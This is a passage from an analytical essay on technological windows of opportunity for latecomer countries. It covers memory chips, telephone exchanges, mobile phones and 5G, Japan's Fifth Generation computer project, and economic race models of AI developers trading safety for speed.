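CXMT is much further behind in HBM. It planned to start limited production of HBM3E, an advanced version, by the end of 2026, although only 20–30% of its chips worked, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. In tests its chips performed more like the previous version, Popa (2026) writes in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, citing sources who spoke to Reuters. The United States tightened controls on exports of advanced HBM to China in December 2024, so CXMT has customers who cannot easily buy elsewhere and may accept a worse and more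 expensive chip. But CXMT also faces restrictions on importing critical equipment, as Hess (2026) reports in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*. Korea took the lead using almost entirely foreign equipment, which China cannot freely import.

China is closer to the lead in flash memory. YMTC, based in Wuhan, became the third-largest supplier by volume in the second quarter of 2026. Counterpoint estimated its share at 14% in August, according to China Economic Review's *China’s YMTC takes place among global top three flash-memory suppliers* (2026), and at 16.5% by October, according to 권 (2026), in *中 YMTC, IPO로 삼성·SK 추격 가속…낸드 출하량 세계 3위*. It was only fifth by revenue because it sells fewer high-value products for data centres. YMTC makes the memory cells and their control circuits on separate wafers and bonds them together, which lets it add layers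 of memory with the equipment it already has. Shin gave flash as one of the reasons the window had narrowed, but it is now the part of the industry where a latecomer has come closest to the lead.

### Did this window close?

On the first of the four tests, memory has many changes that can be dated, but they come every few years. A new generation of chips was not a rare chance in itself, because another would follow. The shifts to 64K and 16M chips mattered because a latecomer was ready to work on two generations at once. The 1986 price floor is the only clear one-off event, and it helped Korea after its firms had entered the market.

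The evidence on the second test is weak. A new generation of chips made every firm's equipment outdated, including the latecomers', while American firms' design skills kept their value. Established firms lost ground mainly because they invested less or chose the wrong method.

Timing does not explain the results on the third test either. Samsung, Hyundai and LG entered within a few years of one another, but only Samsung took the lead quickly. Taiwan's memory makers had the same price floor as Korea's but remained small. Entering in the 1980s may have been necessary, but it was not enough.

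Memory chips pass the fourth test much more clearly than steel. Entry became harder in the 1990s because plants were larger, ramp-up was faster, there were more standards, and the leaders kept investing. This makes memory the best historical example of a window that closed.

The window was open for roughly 20 years, from the Japanese change of strategy in the late 1970s to the mid-1990s. Korean firms needed about eight years from their first chip to Samsung's lead, so a country that wanted to follow the same path probably had to begin by the late 1980s. The window has stayed closed for about 30 years so far. CXMT and YMTC have since entered on a large scale, helped by a huge home market and foreign restrictions that push Chinese customers towards them, but neither leads yet.

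Nobody in Shin's account foresaw the window closing. In the early 1980s, Korean officials thought their country could not enter the industry, just as it was about to succeed. Lee Byung-chul argued that Korean electronics could not survive on assembly alone, but he gave no deadline for Samsung to act. The Japanese leaders expected DRAM to become a simple commodity, which should have made entry easier, but it became more complex. In 2017, Lee and Malerba saw no sign that Korea would soon lose its lead. They have been right so far, but CXMT's share of DRAM revenue more than doubled in the year to mid-2026.

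## Telecoms: digital switches, mobile phones and the race to 5G

Telephone companies usually keep network equipment for many years. For much of the last century most of these companies were state-owned, so a government could give a new domestic supplier its first large customer, which no government could do for Samsung's memory chips. When fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks arrived, politicians and companies made some of the loudest recent claims about a closing window of opportunity.

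### Four countries build a telephone exchange

A telephone exchange connects one caller's line to another's. Older exchanges did this with moving mechanical switches, while digital exchanges turn speech into a stream of numbers that a computer can route. Many developing countries were already short of telephones when digital exchanges arrived. South Korea's official waiting list had 619,000 people on it in 1980. These countries imported expensive foreign exchanges, and their own technicians only installed them.

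Brazil, South Korea, India and China each decided to develop a digital exchange at home. Lee, Mani and Mu (2012) compared the four programmes in *Explaining Divergent Stories of Catch-up in the Telecommunication Equipment Industry*, and Lee (2013) summarises the result in *Capability Failure and Industrial Policy to Move beyond the Middle-Income Trap*. All four began in much the same way, with a government research institute designing the exchange, a ministry or state enterprise funding and coordinating the work, and companies doing the manufacturing.

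Brazil started first. *Pioneering in telephony*, an article in the Brazilian science magazine *Pesquisa FAPESP*, tells the story. In 1973 the University of São Paulo and Telebrás, the state telephone company, agreed to develop a national digital exchange. Three years later the team moved to CPqD, a new Telebrás laboratory. The team's first model, the Trópico R of 1984, served 10,000 customers. It needed no fans, coped with heat and humidity, and failed much less often than imported exchanges. A model for 100,000 lines followed in 1990.

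The Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) developed South Korea's exchange, the TDX, with Samsung, LG, Daewoo and Hanwha. Korean firms first licensed foreign technology. Research reviewed in *Keeping Pace with Globalisation* (Mani 2005) found that they raised the local share of their exchanges from 3% to 70% between 1984 and 1988. The state telephone company, now KT, gave preference to local equipment. ETRI's research on the TDX cost 107 billion won from 1978 to 1993, and sales came to almost 5 trillion won, of which exports made up about a tenth.

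India gave the job of developing telecoms technology to a public laboratory separate from industry. China at first relied on multinational companies for its technology, then encouraged three national champions, two of which had been public laboratories (Mani 2005, *The Dragon vs the Elephant*).

| Country | Start of the programme | Later policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 1970s | Privatisation and an open market | Multinationals' local affiliates dominate; Trópico built 20% of installed digital exchanges |
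| South Korea | Mid-1980s | Continued protection | 76% of KT's lines ran on Korean designs at the end of 2003 |
| India | Mid-1980s | Privatisation and an open market | Multinationals' local affiliates dominate; operators import most network equipment |
| China | Late 1980s | Continued protection | Chinese makers displaced importers and became major exporters |

The dates in the table are Lee's and mark the start of the full programmes, although Korean research spending began earlier. India's telecoms regulator, TRAI (2018), is the source for the country's continued reliance on imports.

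### Why the outcomes differed

The order in which the countries started does not explain the results, since China began last and ended up with the most successful domestic industry, while Brazil's was small even though it began first.

Lee attributes the difference to South Korea and China continuing to protect their new industries while Brazil and India privatised and opened their markets. Brazil fits this explanation fairly well. Its exchange worked and sold, but when the government privatised Telebrás in 1998, telephone companies stopped putting part of their revenue into CPqD's product development. Engineers could continue only by founding a separate company, also called Trópico. The company's sales fell from more than R$200 million in 2008 to R$50 million in 2014, which *Pesquisa FAPESP* blames on inconsistent investment in research.

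Mani traces India's failure further back. The Indian laboratory was technically very good, but it had no strategic direction, and it handed its designs to manufacturers that did no research of their own and could not keep up when the technology changed. Lee calls this "capability failure", in which firms do no research at all rather than too little. He compares industrial policy to schooling, where paying a student's fees does not help much without a good teacher. If Mani is right, protection alone would probably not have saved the Indian industry.

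The two explanations are compatible, but four cases are too few to tell how much each matters. Lee's comparison also simplifies his own view of Brazil. In an interview for *Pesquisa FAPESP*'s *Windows of opportunity* (2018), he said that Brazil had opened its markets late and that its large home market had kept companies from looking abroad. He was talking about the whole economy rather than telephone exchanges, but protection still seems to have helped only where firms were also learning and had a reason to export.

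South Korea also eventually privatised its operator, KT, completing the sale in August 2002. Korean-designed exchanges still served three-quarters of KT's lines at the end of 2003. Exchanges last a long time, so much of that equipment dated from before the sale. But by then Korean manufacturers had had more than 15 years to learn, and they already had finished products and research departments when they faced open competition.

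A national programme could also pay off without producing an industry leader. The average price of a digital exchange in South Korea fell from $491 a line in 1989 to about $237 in 1993. The economist Lynn Mytelka, whom Mani cites, found a similar effect in Brazil and argued that having a domestic alternative gives a government more bargaining power with foreign suppliers. Brazil's programme may therefore have been worth the money even though its catch-up was aborted.

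By the four tests, digital exchanges were an unusual window. Telephone companies went digital over many years, so the window has no single opening date, and the change did not make the leaders' skills worthless. Ericsson of Sweden and Lucent of the United States built digital exchanges and still supplied 24% of KT's lines in 2003. The opening came mainly from unmet demand and from governments that controlled the purchasing. All four countries took it, so comparing them shows more about how to use a window than about what happens to a country that ignores one.

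Entry did become harder, but largely because the product disappeared. Korean output of public exchanges fell from $749 million in 1998 to $244 million in 2002, and about three-quarters of the 2002 output was a newer type that sends voice and data in small packets. Internet-based systems then replaced exchanges altogether. The Koreans and Chinese kept the ability to build the next product, and Lee traces their strength in wireless equipment to the skills they had built up in wired networks.

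### Motorola, Nokia, then Apple and Samsung

The American company Motorola invented the mobile phone and led the market while networks were analogue. Nokia of Finland took the lead in the second half of the 1990s, after Europe adopted GSM, a digital standard. Samsung overtook Nokia in the early 2010s, when smartphones replaced simpler phones, and Apple became the other main winner.

Each of these changes followed a technical break, but a break alone was not enough. Giachetti and Marchi (2017), in *Successive changes in leadership in the worldwide mobile phone industry*, studied the industry from the early 1980s to 2012 and found that a change of leader was more likely when a firm competed aggressively while a significant window was open. They measured aggressiveness by how many different actions a firm took against its rivals and how forcefully it took them.

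The arrival of third-generation (3G) networks, which made mobile internet practical, did not displace Nokia as the largest phone maker. The first 3G network opened in Japan in 2001, and Nokia kept its position for another decade. The earlier move to digital networks had made Motorola's analogue expertise less valuable, but for 3G Nokia mostly had to add a new radio to phones it already sold well. The smartphone did change what customers were buying, because software and applications came to matter more than the telephone.

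A single industry can also contain several markets that change at different times. Giachetti and Mensah (2023), in *Catching-up during technological windows of opportunity*, followed 31 phone makers in India from 2003 to 2020, treating smartphones and basic "feature phones" as separate categories. The two coexisted for years, so a break in one did not necessarily disturb the leader in the other. In their account, a challenger's chance of closing the gap depends on three things:

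- **The leader's position elsewhere.** A firm that also leads another category may pay less attention to a break in this one.
- **The challenger's own business.** It matters how much of the challenger's sales come from the category that is changing.
- **The size of the category.** Firms attend to a category partly according to how large it is next to the others.

This helps explain why an incumbent can see a new technology coming and still respond badly. Its managers have other, profitable products to look after.

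Samsung's rise also depended on choices that South Korea had made long before the smartphone. In the 1990s the government adopted CDMA, a digital standard that lets many calls share the same radio frequencies by giving each its own code. The American company Qualcomm had designed it, but nobody had yet run a commercial network with it. In *Making a Technological Catch-up*, Lee (2005) identifies picking the wrong standard and having no initial market for the product as the two main risks in leapfrogging. Making CDMA the national standard guaranteed customers at home, but it could still prove the wrong choice, and most of the world chose a different standard, GSM.

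The gamble on CDMA still paid off. ETRI and the Korean manufacturers put the technology into commercial use in 1996 after spending 78 billion won on research. By 2003 its sales had reached 54 trillion won, more than a third of which came from exports. Samsung already had more than a decade of experience making digital phones when it produced the smartphones that Lee later described as leapfrogging. In about 2004, mobile phones and networks already made up 94% of its telecoms business.

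Phones pass the first two tests better than exchanges do. GSM service began in 1991 and Apple's first iPhone went on sale in 2007, and both made much of the leader's knowledge less valuable. The evidence on the third test is thinner. Landini, Lee and Malerba (2017) built the simulation in *A history-friendly model of the successive changes in industrial leadership* around phones and semiconductors because disruptive technology had mattered in both. The model's success in reproducing changes of leader is therefore not independent evidence that breaks cause them. Apple's rise also shows that a window can help an outsider from a rich country with strong software skills as easily as it helps a latecomer.

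The answer to the fourth test depends on the part of the industry. Chinese companies such as Xiaomi, founded in 2010, entered after the smartphone had arrived and still became some of the world's largest phone makers. But two smartphone operating systems, Apple's and Google's, quickly came to dominate, and even Microsoft failed to establish a third. Companies from a country that missed the start could still sell phones, but they had to use someone else's operating system.

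### The race to launch 5G

5G networks carry more data than 4G networks, with shorter delays, and can connect many more devices. Companies and politicians began calling their rollout a race several years before the first network opened. In January 2017 a study that Qualcomm commissioned from the research firm IHS Markit forecast that 5G would support up to $12.3 trillion of goods and services worldwide in 2035. In 2018 the consulting firm Deloitte argued that the first countries to adopt 5G could keep a competitive advantage for more than a decade. The same year, the American wireless industry's trade association warned that the United States was behind China and South Korea, and in April 2019 President Trump called 5G a race that America must win.

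Most people making these claims did not say that a late country would lose for good, but a decade's disadvantage is still a strong claim. Several of them also had a commercial interest in promoting 5G. Qualcomm makes 5G chips, and American operators wanted more radio spectrum and easier approval for antenna sites. The $12.3 trillion forecast covers the whole world's gain from using 5G, not what a country would lose by launching two years after its neighbour.

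South Korea was the first country to launch 5G service, about two hours ahead of the United States. Its three operators had planned to start on 5 April 2019, but brought the launch forward to the night of 3 April when they heard that Verizon was about to go first. Their first customers were a handful of celebrities. China followed in November 2019 and India in October 2022.

Launching 5G first did not give Korea or the United States the lead in network equipment. In 2024 Samsung was still only the fifth-largest supplier of mobile network equipment, behind Huawei and ZTE of China, Ericsson, and Nokia, which had moved into networks after losing its lead in phones. The United States has no supplier of comparable size. Huawei was already the largest maker of telecoms equipment before any 5G network opened. *Beyond Planning* (2025), a paper from the Indian government's think tank, NITI Aayog,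 acknowledges that Huawei stayed a leader despite American sanctions.

Evidence from earlier generations that launching first matters is mixed. The best supporting example is Finland, where an operator opened the first commercial GSM network in 1991, a few years before Nokia took the lead in phones. But Japan was first with 3G, and its phone makers never became world leaders. The first 4G networks opened in Stockholm and Oslo in December 2009, and Nokia lost its lead soon afterwards. Huawei built the Oslo network four years before China had a commercial 4G service, which suggests that late deployment at home is not necessarily fatal to a supplier.

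American advocates of a 5G race often credited 4G with giving the United States its lead in mobile applications. They probably had part of this backwards, because Apple and Google launched their smartphone systems in 2007 and 2008, before the country had a large 4G network. Fast networks made those systems more useful, but they don't explain the American lead by themselves, since many other countries had them too.

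Early 5G launches benefited users less than advertised. In 2023 South Korea's Fair Trade Commission fined the country's three operators 33.6 billion won for exaggerating 5G speeds. They had advertised up to 20 gigabits a second, but customers got less than one on average. The government also took back the operators' licences for the highest-frequency band, because they had built too few of the promised base stations. The effect of an early launch on national income is harder to measure, because the countries that launched early were mostly rich and well connected already, and the COVID-19 pandemic began within a year of the first launches.

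An Indian consortium that includes C-DOT, the state telecoms laboratory, and Tata Consultancy Services has built 4G and 5G equipment. According to Das Gupta, a journalist at *Business Standard*, the communications minister Ashwini Vaishnaw promised that India would have a leading position in telecoms technology within three years. The state operator opened its nationwide 4G network on the consortium's equipment in September 2025, nearly 16 years after 4G networks opened in Stockholm and Oslo. The late start evidently did not prevent India from building a working network. It is much less clear that operators in other countries will buy the equipment, and the state operator's use of it does not prove that they will.

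### The security argument

Security was a better reason for governments to care about 5G than the prospect of being first. A supplier of network equipment maintains its software for years, and a hostile government might force the supplier to spy on traffic or shut the network down. The risk depends on who builds the network and how well the operator can check the equipment, and it would be the same whether a country launched in 2019 or 2025.

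Countries weighed this risk differently. The United States pressed its partners to exclude Huawei, but in 2019 India still invited the company to discuss its 5G plans (Institute of South Asian Studies, 2023). China had reportedly warned India that it might retaliate if India blocked Huawei. In 2021, after a deadly border clash between Indian and Chinese troops, India approved 5G trials that left out Chinese suppliers.

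Britain knowingly accepted a slower 5G rollout to remove Huawei from its 5G networks. In July 2020 the government banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year, and ordered them to remove what they had by the end of 2027. Ministers estimated that this and earlier restrictions would delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion. Accepting that delay would have been reckless if a late country permanently lost its chance.

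Security does impose a kind of deadline, since excluding a supplier is cheaper before installing its equipment than afterwards. But this is a reason to finish the security review before building the network, which may mean launching later.

The 5G race rested more on rhetoric than the other two episodes did. The launch of 5G is easy to date, but it did not make the leading suppliers' knowledge less useful. Most early networks ran on the existing 4G core, the central system that manages connections, so operators had reason to stay with their current suppliers. Countries that launched first have not clearly done better than similar ones that waited, and there is no evidence that a two-year delay shut anyone out.

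A new generation of mobile networks also arrives about every ten years, and the industry expects 6G in about 2030. Lee argues that latecomers should favour technologies with a short cycle, in which old knowledge loses its value quickly and new openings appear often. However, memory chips became hard to enter despite their short cycle.

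## Japan's Fifth Generation computer project and the programmes it provoked

In the early 1980s, American and European governments started or enlarged artificial intelligence research programmes, partly because they expected Japan to take the lead. Fear of a rival had larger effects then than in the 5G race, which mostly changed when operators launched networks they were going to build anyway.

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) held a conference to announce the Fifth Generation computer project. *Introduction to the fifth generation*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, notes that MITI presented it alongside national projects in supercomputing and robotics. MITI classed computers built with vacuum tubes as the first generation and those built with transistors as the second. Fifth-generation machines were meant to store knowledge and reason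 with it. Work began in 1982 and was planned to last ten years.

### A different kind of computer

Most computers of the time carried out instructions one after another, in an order the programmer specified. The Japanese researchers instead chose logic programming, in which the programmer enters facts and rules and then asks a question. For example, a fact might be that Anna is Ben's mother, and a rule that a parent's mother is a grandmother. The computer searches for a chain of rules that leads to an answer. A machine with many processors can explore several chains at once, so in principle a logic program runs faster on it without being rewritten.

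The Fifth Generation project was an attempt at leapfrogging. American companies, above all IBM, had decades of experience with sequential machines, and their customers owned software that ran on them. If future computers mainly reasoned with stored knowledge, much of that experience would lose its value. American AI researchers also worked mostly in Lisp rather than in logic languages, the best known of which, Prolog, came from Europe.

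MITI's stated aims had less to do with beating other countries, and none depended on acting before a window of opportunity closed. *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*, from the Japanese computing society's IPSJ Computer Museum, describes a policy of becoming technologically advanced while making an international contribution. Officials also wanted to answer the charge that Japan only exploited other countries' ideas, and they planned to share the results with foreign researchers.

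### Cost and results

MITI founded a central laboratory, ICOT, and Japanese computer and electronics companies lent it staff. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the cost at ¥54.15 billion, about $417 million, and the number of young engineers employed at around 100. They first built machines that ran logic programs one step at a time, then machines that ran them in parallel. The project closed in March 1993, a year later than planned.

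In 1983 Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office of the American military research agency DARPA, explained why it is difficult to divide reasoning among many processors. A program can split an arithmetical calculation before starting it, but has to split a reasoning task while the task is running, because nobody knows in advance which lines of search will matter.

Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, credited Japan's Fifth Generation project with "enormous gains" from parallelism and with showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both machines and software. Bibel worked on automated reasoning, so he was assessing a project that had invested in his own field. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, thought the most valuable part was the original plan, which brought together Japan's experts, built a consensus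 and passed it on to industry.

The project was a commercial failure. In June 1992 *The New York Times* ran an article headed "'Fifth Generation' Became Japan's Lost Generation". Thayer Watkins of San José State University, drawing on that article, says one benefit was the training of hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers. That number is far larger than ICOT's own staff, so it presumably includes people at the companies.

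Computer buyers never moved from sequential machines to logic machines, so American companies' skills kept their value. The project therefore fails the second test for a window of opportunity. When AI became a large industry, its systems learned from data instead of applying written rules. A country that had ignored logic machines in 1982 would have missed little of the technology it needed later.

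### The language of urgency

Japan's success in memory chips made the threat credible. In 1983 the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, subtitled "Japan's computer challenge to the world". A magazine text of the same title (Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1984) opens with the ancient Chinese strategist Sun Tzu and mentions that Japanese naval officers memorised his treatise in the Second World War. Feigenbaum told a committee of the House of Representatives that reasoning machines were "the manifest destiny of computing".

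Time's *A U.S. high-tech combine* described a "formidable new Japanese industrial threat" to America's 42% share of the world computer market. The computer designer Gordon Bell wrote of a "deep and continuing concern" about American competitiveness that began with the 1981 announcement (Bell 1985, in *Microelectronic Competitiveness*). William Norris, head of the computer company Control Data, proposed banning Japanese graduate students from American universities, though Multinational Monitor (1984) reported that the idea had flopped. European officials spoke of "economic survival".

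Many computer scientists thought Feigenbaum was exaggerating. His colleagues derided him as "chicken little" while Congress treated him as a prophet, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of DARPA's programme.

### What was already planned

*Project START*, another article in *Communications of the ACM*, presents the American consortium MCC, the European programme ESPRIT and Britain's Alvey Programme as responses to Japan's project. According to the records, how far this was true varied from case to case.

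Japan's announcement influenced ESPRIT, the European Strategic Programme on Research in Information Technology, less than it influenced the other programmes. *Business Forums and Industrial Policy* (Salén and Ballor, 2026) draws on the files of Étienne Davignon, the European commissioner for industry. Officials had discussed a common technology programme since 1974 and proposed one in 1976, but France and Germany objected that it would compete with their national programmes. Davignon then turned to companies in the field, and from early 1980 he regularly met the heads of the twelve largest. They began planning joint research in early 1981, months before the Japanese conference.

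These companies worried at least as much about the United States. Eight out of ten computers sold in Europe were American imports, and IBM was ten times the size of its nearest competitor there. But Davignon's staff also studied Japan's methods. An internal memorandum of February 1983 was headed "ESPRIT: HOW MITI WOULD DO IT!" ESPRIT's goal was about 30% of the world market within ten years.

European governments adopted the first phase of ESPRIT on 28 February 1984 (Council of the European Communities, *Council Decision of 11 April 1988*, 1988). The Community paid half the cost of joint projects and the companies paid the rest. In an interview with the European Commission, Davignon recalled that he had asked for €900 million or €1 billion and France offered €600 million.

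American officials also had plans before they could cite a Japanese threat to justify them. Kahn believed that tight budgets in the 1970s had left computer research underfunded, and that chips, computer design and AI software were all ready for rapid progress. He made this case to DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, in the autumn of 1981, just as Japan was presenting its project. Roland and Shiman treat the timing as a coincidence.

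In his first written proposal, in September 1982, Kahn used competition with Japan to justify the size of the budget. He called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field" and warned that Japan planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general AI technology. DARPA spent about $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative between 1983 and 1993, more than twice what the Fifth Generation cost, although its spending also covered chips and military prototypes.

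In May 1983 Kahn produced a new draft with the Soviet Union as the rival. The executive summary of the published plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), does not mention Japan. It justifies the programme by military needs and recent technical advances, proposes $50 million for 1984 and $150 million for 1986, and says the programme will bring benefits "if we seize the moment".

Cooper visited Japan and concluded that its researchers were far behind and on the wrong technical path, but he still invoked the Japanese threat in private talks with members of Congress. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he said later. The tactic worked, and one influential congressional aide told him that DARPA seemed indifferent to Japan and should spend substantially more than the $50 million it had requested.

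Cooper gave this account years later, and he may have preferred to be remembered as shrewd rather than frightened. But it fits the documents, because the main technical goals survived while the named enemy changed. It suggests that a deadline can raise spending even if the officials who invoke it do not believe in it, as long as the legislators who approve the money do.

Fear of Japan played a larger part in the creation of the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research company owned jointly by competing firms. Norris convened 18 industry leaders in early 1982, partly because Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's computer science laboratory, had been warning about the Fifth Generation. Ten companies founded MCC, and by 1985 it had 21 members and a yearly research budget of nearly $70 million. Companies that paid for a project had exclusive use of its patents for three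 years. Congress helped in 1984 by reducing the damages that firms risked under antitrust law when they did research together.

Even so, American cooperation on chips had begun earlier. The Defense Department started a programme with six large contractors in 1979, and about 40 companies set up a fund for university semiconductor research in 1982. American firms were already losing the memory market to Japan, so they might well have founded something like MCC without the Fifth Generation.

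Britain's response was the most direct. A government mission of academics, civil servants and business people attended the October 1981 conference, and Japan invited Britain to join the project. Talks between the British computer maker ICL and Fujitsu suggested that cooperation would be possible only in a few specific areas. John Alvey, head of research at British Telecom, then led a committee that reported in 1982. Stansell writes in *Alvey Provides Model for Collaboration* that the report broke a deadlock caused by battles between government departments and hostility between university and industrial researchers.

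The Alvey Programme began in June 1983, with a budget of £350 million over five years. Keliher (1987), in *Policy-making in information technology*, asks why a government that advocated withdrawal from the market put public money into one of the country's fastest-growing industries. Fear of Japan is plausibly part of the answer, since Britain's own needs had not been enough to end the deadlock. Sweden founded a computer science institute in 1985 in response to ICOT.

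### What the programmes left behind

Most evaluations of the European programmes found better results in skills and research links than in industry. Brian Oakley, who directed Alvey from 1983 to 1987, conceded that its effect on industry was less than it might have been. In *Look Back in Alvey*, he says that the programme improved collaboration between companies and universities and trained a pool of skilled technologists, but that support for research alone does not create a high-technology industry. Stansell adds that Alvey drew leading scientists back to Britain.

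ESPRIT had similar weaknesses. Salén and Ballor quote the political scientists John Peterson and Margaret Sharp, who thought it subsidised "lazy" national champions at the expense of new companies. In the first open competition for funds, projects from the twelve large firms received more than 70% of the budget. Robb Wilmot, ICL's managing director, suspected that about half of the twelve wanted only the money and did not really intend to cooperate.

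Governments still renewed ESPRIT three times. When the first phase ran out, 3,000 researchers and 200 projects depended on the second, according to The Scientist's *Esprit Funds 2nd Phase of Work*. ESPRIT also became the largest industrial part of the first Framework Programme, the European Community's research funding system. The Framework Programmes grew from €3.8 billion for 1983–87 to €94.1 billion for 2021–27, though these totals are not adjusted for inflation and cover many fields besides computing. This funding system is probably the most durable result of any of the four programmes, and it came from ESPRIT, the one least connected to the Fifth Generation.

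MCC quickly moved away from its original purpose. *Cooperation is key*, an interview with its first president, described the goal as American "supercomputer dominance in the 1990s marketplace". Fischetti (1986) reported in *A review of progress at MCC* that by March 1986 MCC's objectives no longer included "beating Japan". Members had invested about $300 million by the early 1990s, and Texas Monthly's *Is MCC Obsolete?* later described the company as desperately needing a saviour.

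Strategic Computing never produced the machine intelligence it had promised. Its managers dropped the weaker parts and continued the stronger ones as "high performance computing". Roland and Shiman count several remarkable technical successes but do not credit the programme with beating Japan, because the Japanese machines that had alarmed Congress never became a commercial threat.

### Where safety came in

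These programmes are a test of competitive pressure, but they provide little evidence of how it affects safety. They funded research and prototypes rather than widely used products, and no government had AI safety rules that it could weaken or postpone to save time.

The closest thing to a safety debate was about weapons. DARPA's plan envisaged vehicles that could carry out attack missions on their own, and it expected "almost complete reliance" on automated systems in any defence against nuclear missiles. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which grew out of an online discussion at a Xerox laboratory, argued that computers were too unreliable for such decisions. Its members objected to what DARPA wanted to build rather than the pace of the work. Roland and Shiman write that the group's opposition raised the programme's credibility in the Pentagon.

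## What race models predict when a latecomer faces a deadline

Neither the industrial races nor the computing programmes of the 1980s show clearly how a deadline affects safety. Economists and political scientists have studied the question with formal models in which competitors weigh the gain from arriving early against the harm that haste can cause. Most of these models include rivals but no deadline, so it is easier to begin with a single actor facing a deadline.

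### One country and one deadline

Suppose a country can reach an AI goal in two years if it skips safety work and in three if it doesn't. Arriving while the window is open is worth 100, and arriving later is worth nothing. Entry lowers the payoff by 10, and each year before arrival lowers it by another 5. Skipping safety work also brings a 30% chance of an accident with a loss of 60, which is an expected loss of 18. If the window is still open at three years, doing the safety work yields 100 − 10 − 15 = 75, and skipping it yields 100 − 10 − 10 − 18 = 62.

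| Length of the window | Careful work pays | Hasty work pays | Staying out pays | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three years or more | 75 | 62 | 0 | Careful work |
| Two years, but less than three | −25 | 62 | 0 | Hasty work |
| Less than two years | −25 | −38 | 0 | Staying out |

The deadline makes an accident more likely only when the window lasts between two and three years. If the window is longer, the country has time to be careful, and if it is shorter, the country does not enter the race.

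The choice depends on how long officials think the window will last, even if they are wrong. If they expect it to close in two and a half years but it stays open for ten, they skip the safety work, earn 62 instead of 75 and run an unnecessary 30% risk of an accident. If they wrongly think they have only eighteen months, they stay out and give up 75.

Officials are rarely certain how long the window will stay open, and a little doubt is enough to change the result. Suppose they are sure of two years but not of three. Careful work is then the better choice only if they put the chance of a three-year window above 87%. A minister who sees a one-in-five chance that the window will close early therefore has a reason to cut safety, even though he expects it to stay open.

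Penalties for accidents also work less well under a deadline. When the window is long, the country does better to work carefully once its loss from an accident exceeds about 17. When the window lasts between two and three years, that loss has to reach about 267 before the country would rather stay out. These figures exclude harm to anyone else. If an accident also did 250 of harm to other countries, the hasty country would still go ahead, even though the expected harm to them, 75, would exceed its own gain of 62.

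### Rivals who cut corners

If the window closes when the first competitor arrives, one country's mistake about its deadline can shorten another's window. A country that wrongly believes it has two and a half years will skip safety work and arrive after two. A neighbour that had planned to take three years and work carefully must then hurry as well or give up.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of rivals who cut corners. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner gets 1 if its AI works, which happens with a probability equal to its safety level. Otherwise there is a disaster, and everyone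 gets 0.

The model assumes that all teams mind losing to the same degree, called enmity. Enmity is 0 if they do not care who succeeds and 1 if they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose every team knows every team's capability, the strongest team leads the next by 0.3, and enmity is 1. The second team can win only by setting its safety 0.3 below the leader's. The leader's success is worth nothing to the second team, so it will do this if it still has any chance of building a working AI. The leader can prevent that only by lowering its own safety to 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the leader can keep its safety at 0.6, because the second team then gains nothing by undercutting it.

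The following table gives the probability of disaster, calculated from the formulas in the paper, when capability can be anything from 0 to 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

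More teams, more enmity between them and, less obviously, more information all raise the risk. However, extra teams make the race slightly safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than safety cuts. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

The model fits a middle power poorly because it has no deadline and no option to drop out, and it draws every team's capability from the same range. If everyone can see that a country is far behind, its entry does not affect the leader's safety, which depends only on the gap to the second team. Its entry matters when it catches up with one of the leaders, or when nobody knows how capable it is.

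A competitor that overestimates its rival may also raise the risk by putting too much into capability and too little into safety, according to *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). American warnings about Japan's computer project overestimated a rival in this way, though no safety rules were at stake. According to the same article, a competitor that learns it is far behind may leave the prize to its opponent, which lowers the risk.

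### Laggards that give up and laggards that gamble

Economists call this the discouragement effect, in which a competitor too far behind to win reduces its effort or drops out. *Dynamic Contests* (Konrad, 2010) explains it with a contest like a tennis match, in which the first player to win three sets takes the prize. Suppose one player needs one more set and the other needs two. If the trailing player wins the next set, the players are level with one set to play. They would then compete so hard that their combined effort would, on average, equal the value of the prize. The trailing player therefore gains nothing by drawing level and has no reason to try.

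This extreme result assumes that whoever makes the greater effort always wins. If effort only improves the odds, as buying more tickets does in a lottery, the trailing player still has a quarter of the prize to gain from the next set, while the leader has three-quarters. The trailing player keeps trying, but makes only a third of the leader's effort.

In a patent race, even a tiny head start can be enough to make a rival drop out. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, modelled two firms in a race where both would lose money if neither ever gave up. If the firm that starts first can always stay ahead in experience, the follower drops out immediately, even though it might have made the discovery first by luck. The follower stays only if it has some way to become the favourite. It can have one when research comes in separate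 stages, because it may finish the first stage before the leader does.

A window of opportunity in Lee and Malerba's sense acts much like a new stage of research. When a new technology devalues the leader's experience, a latecomer can become the favourite and has a reason to enter. Once the window closes, race models predict that latecomers will stop competing rather than race harder.

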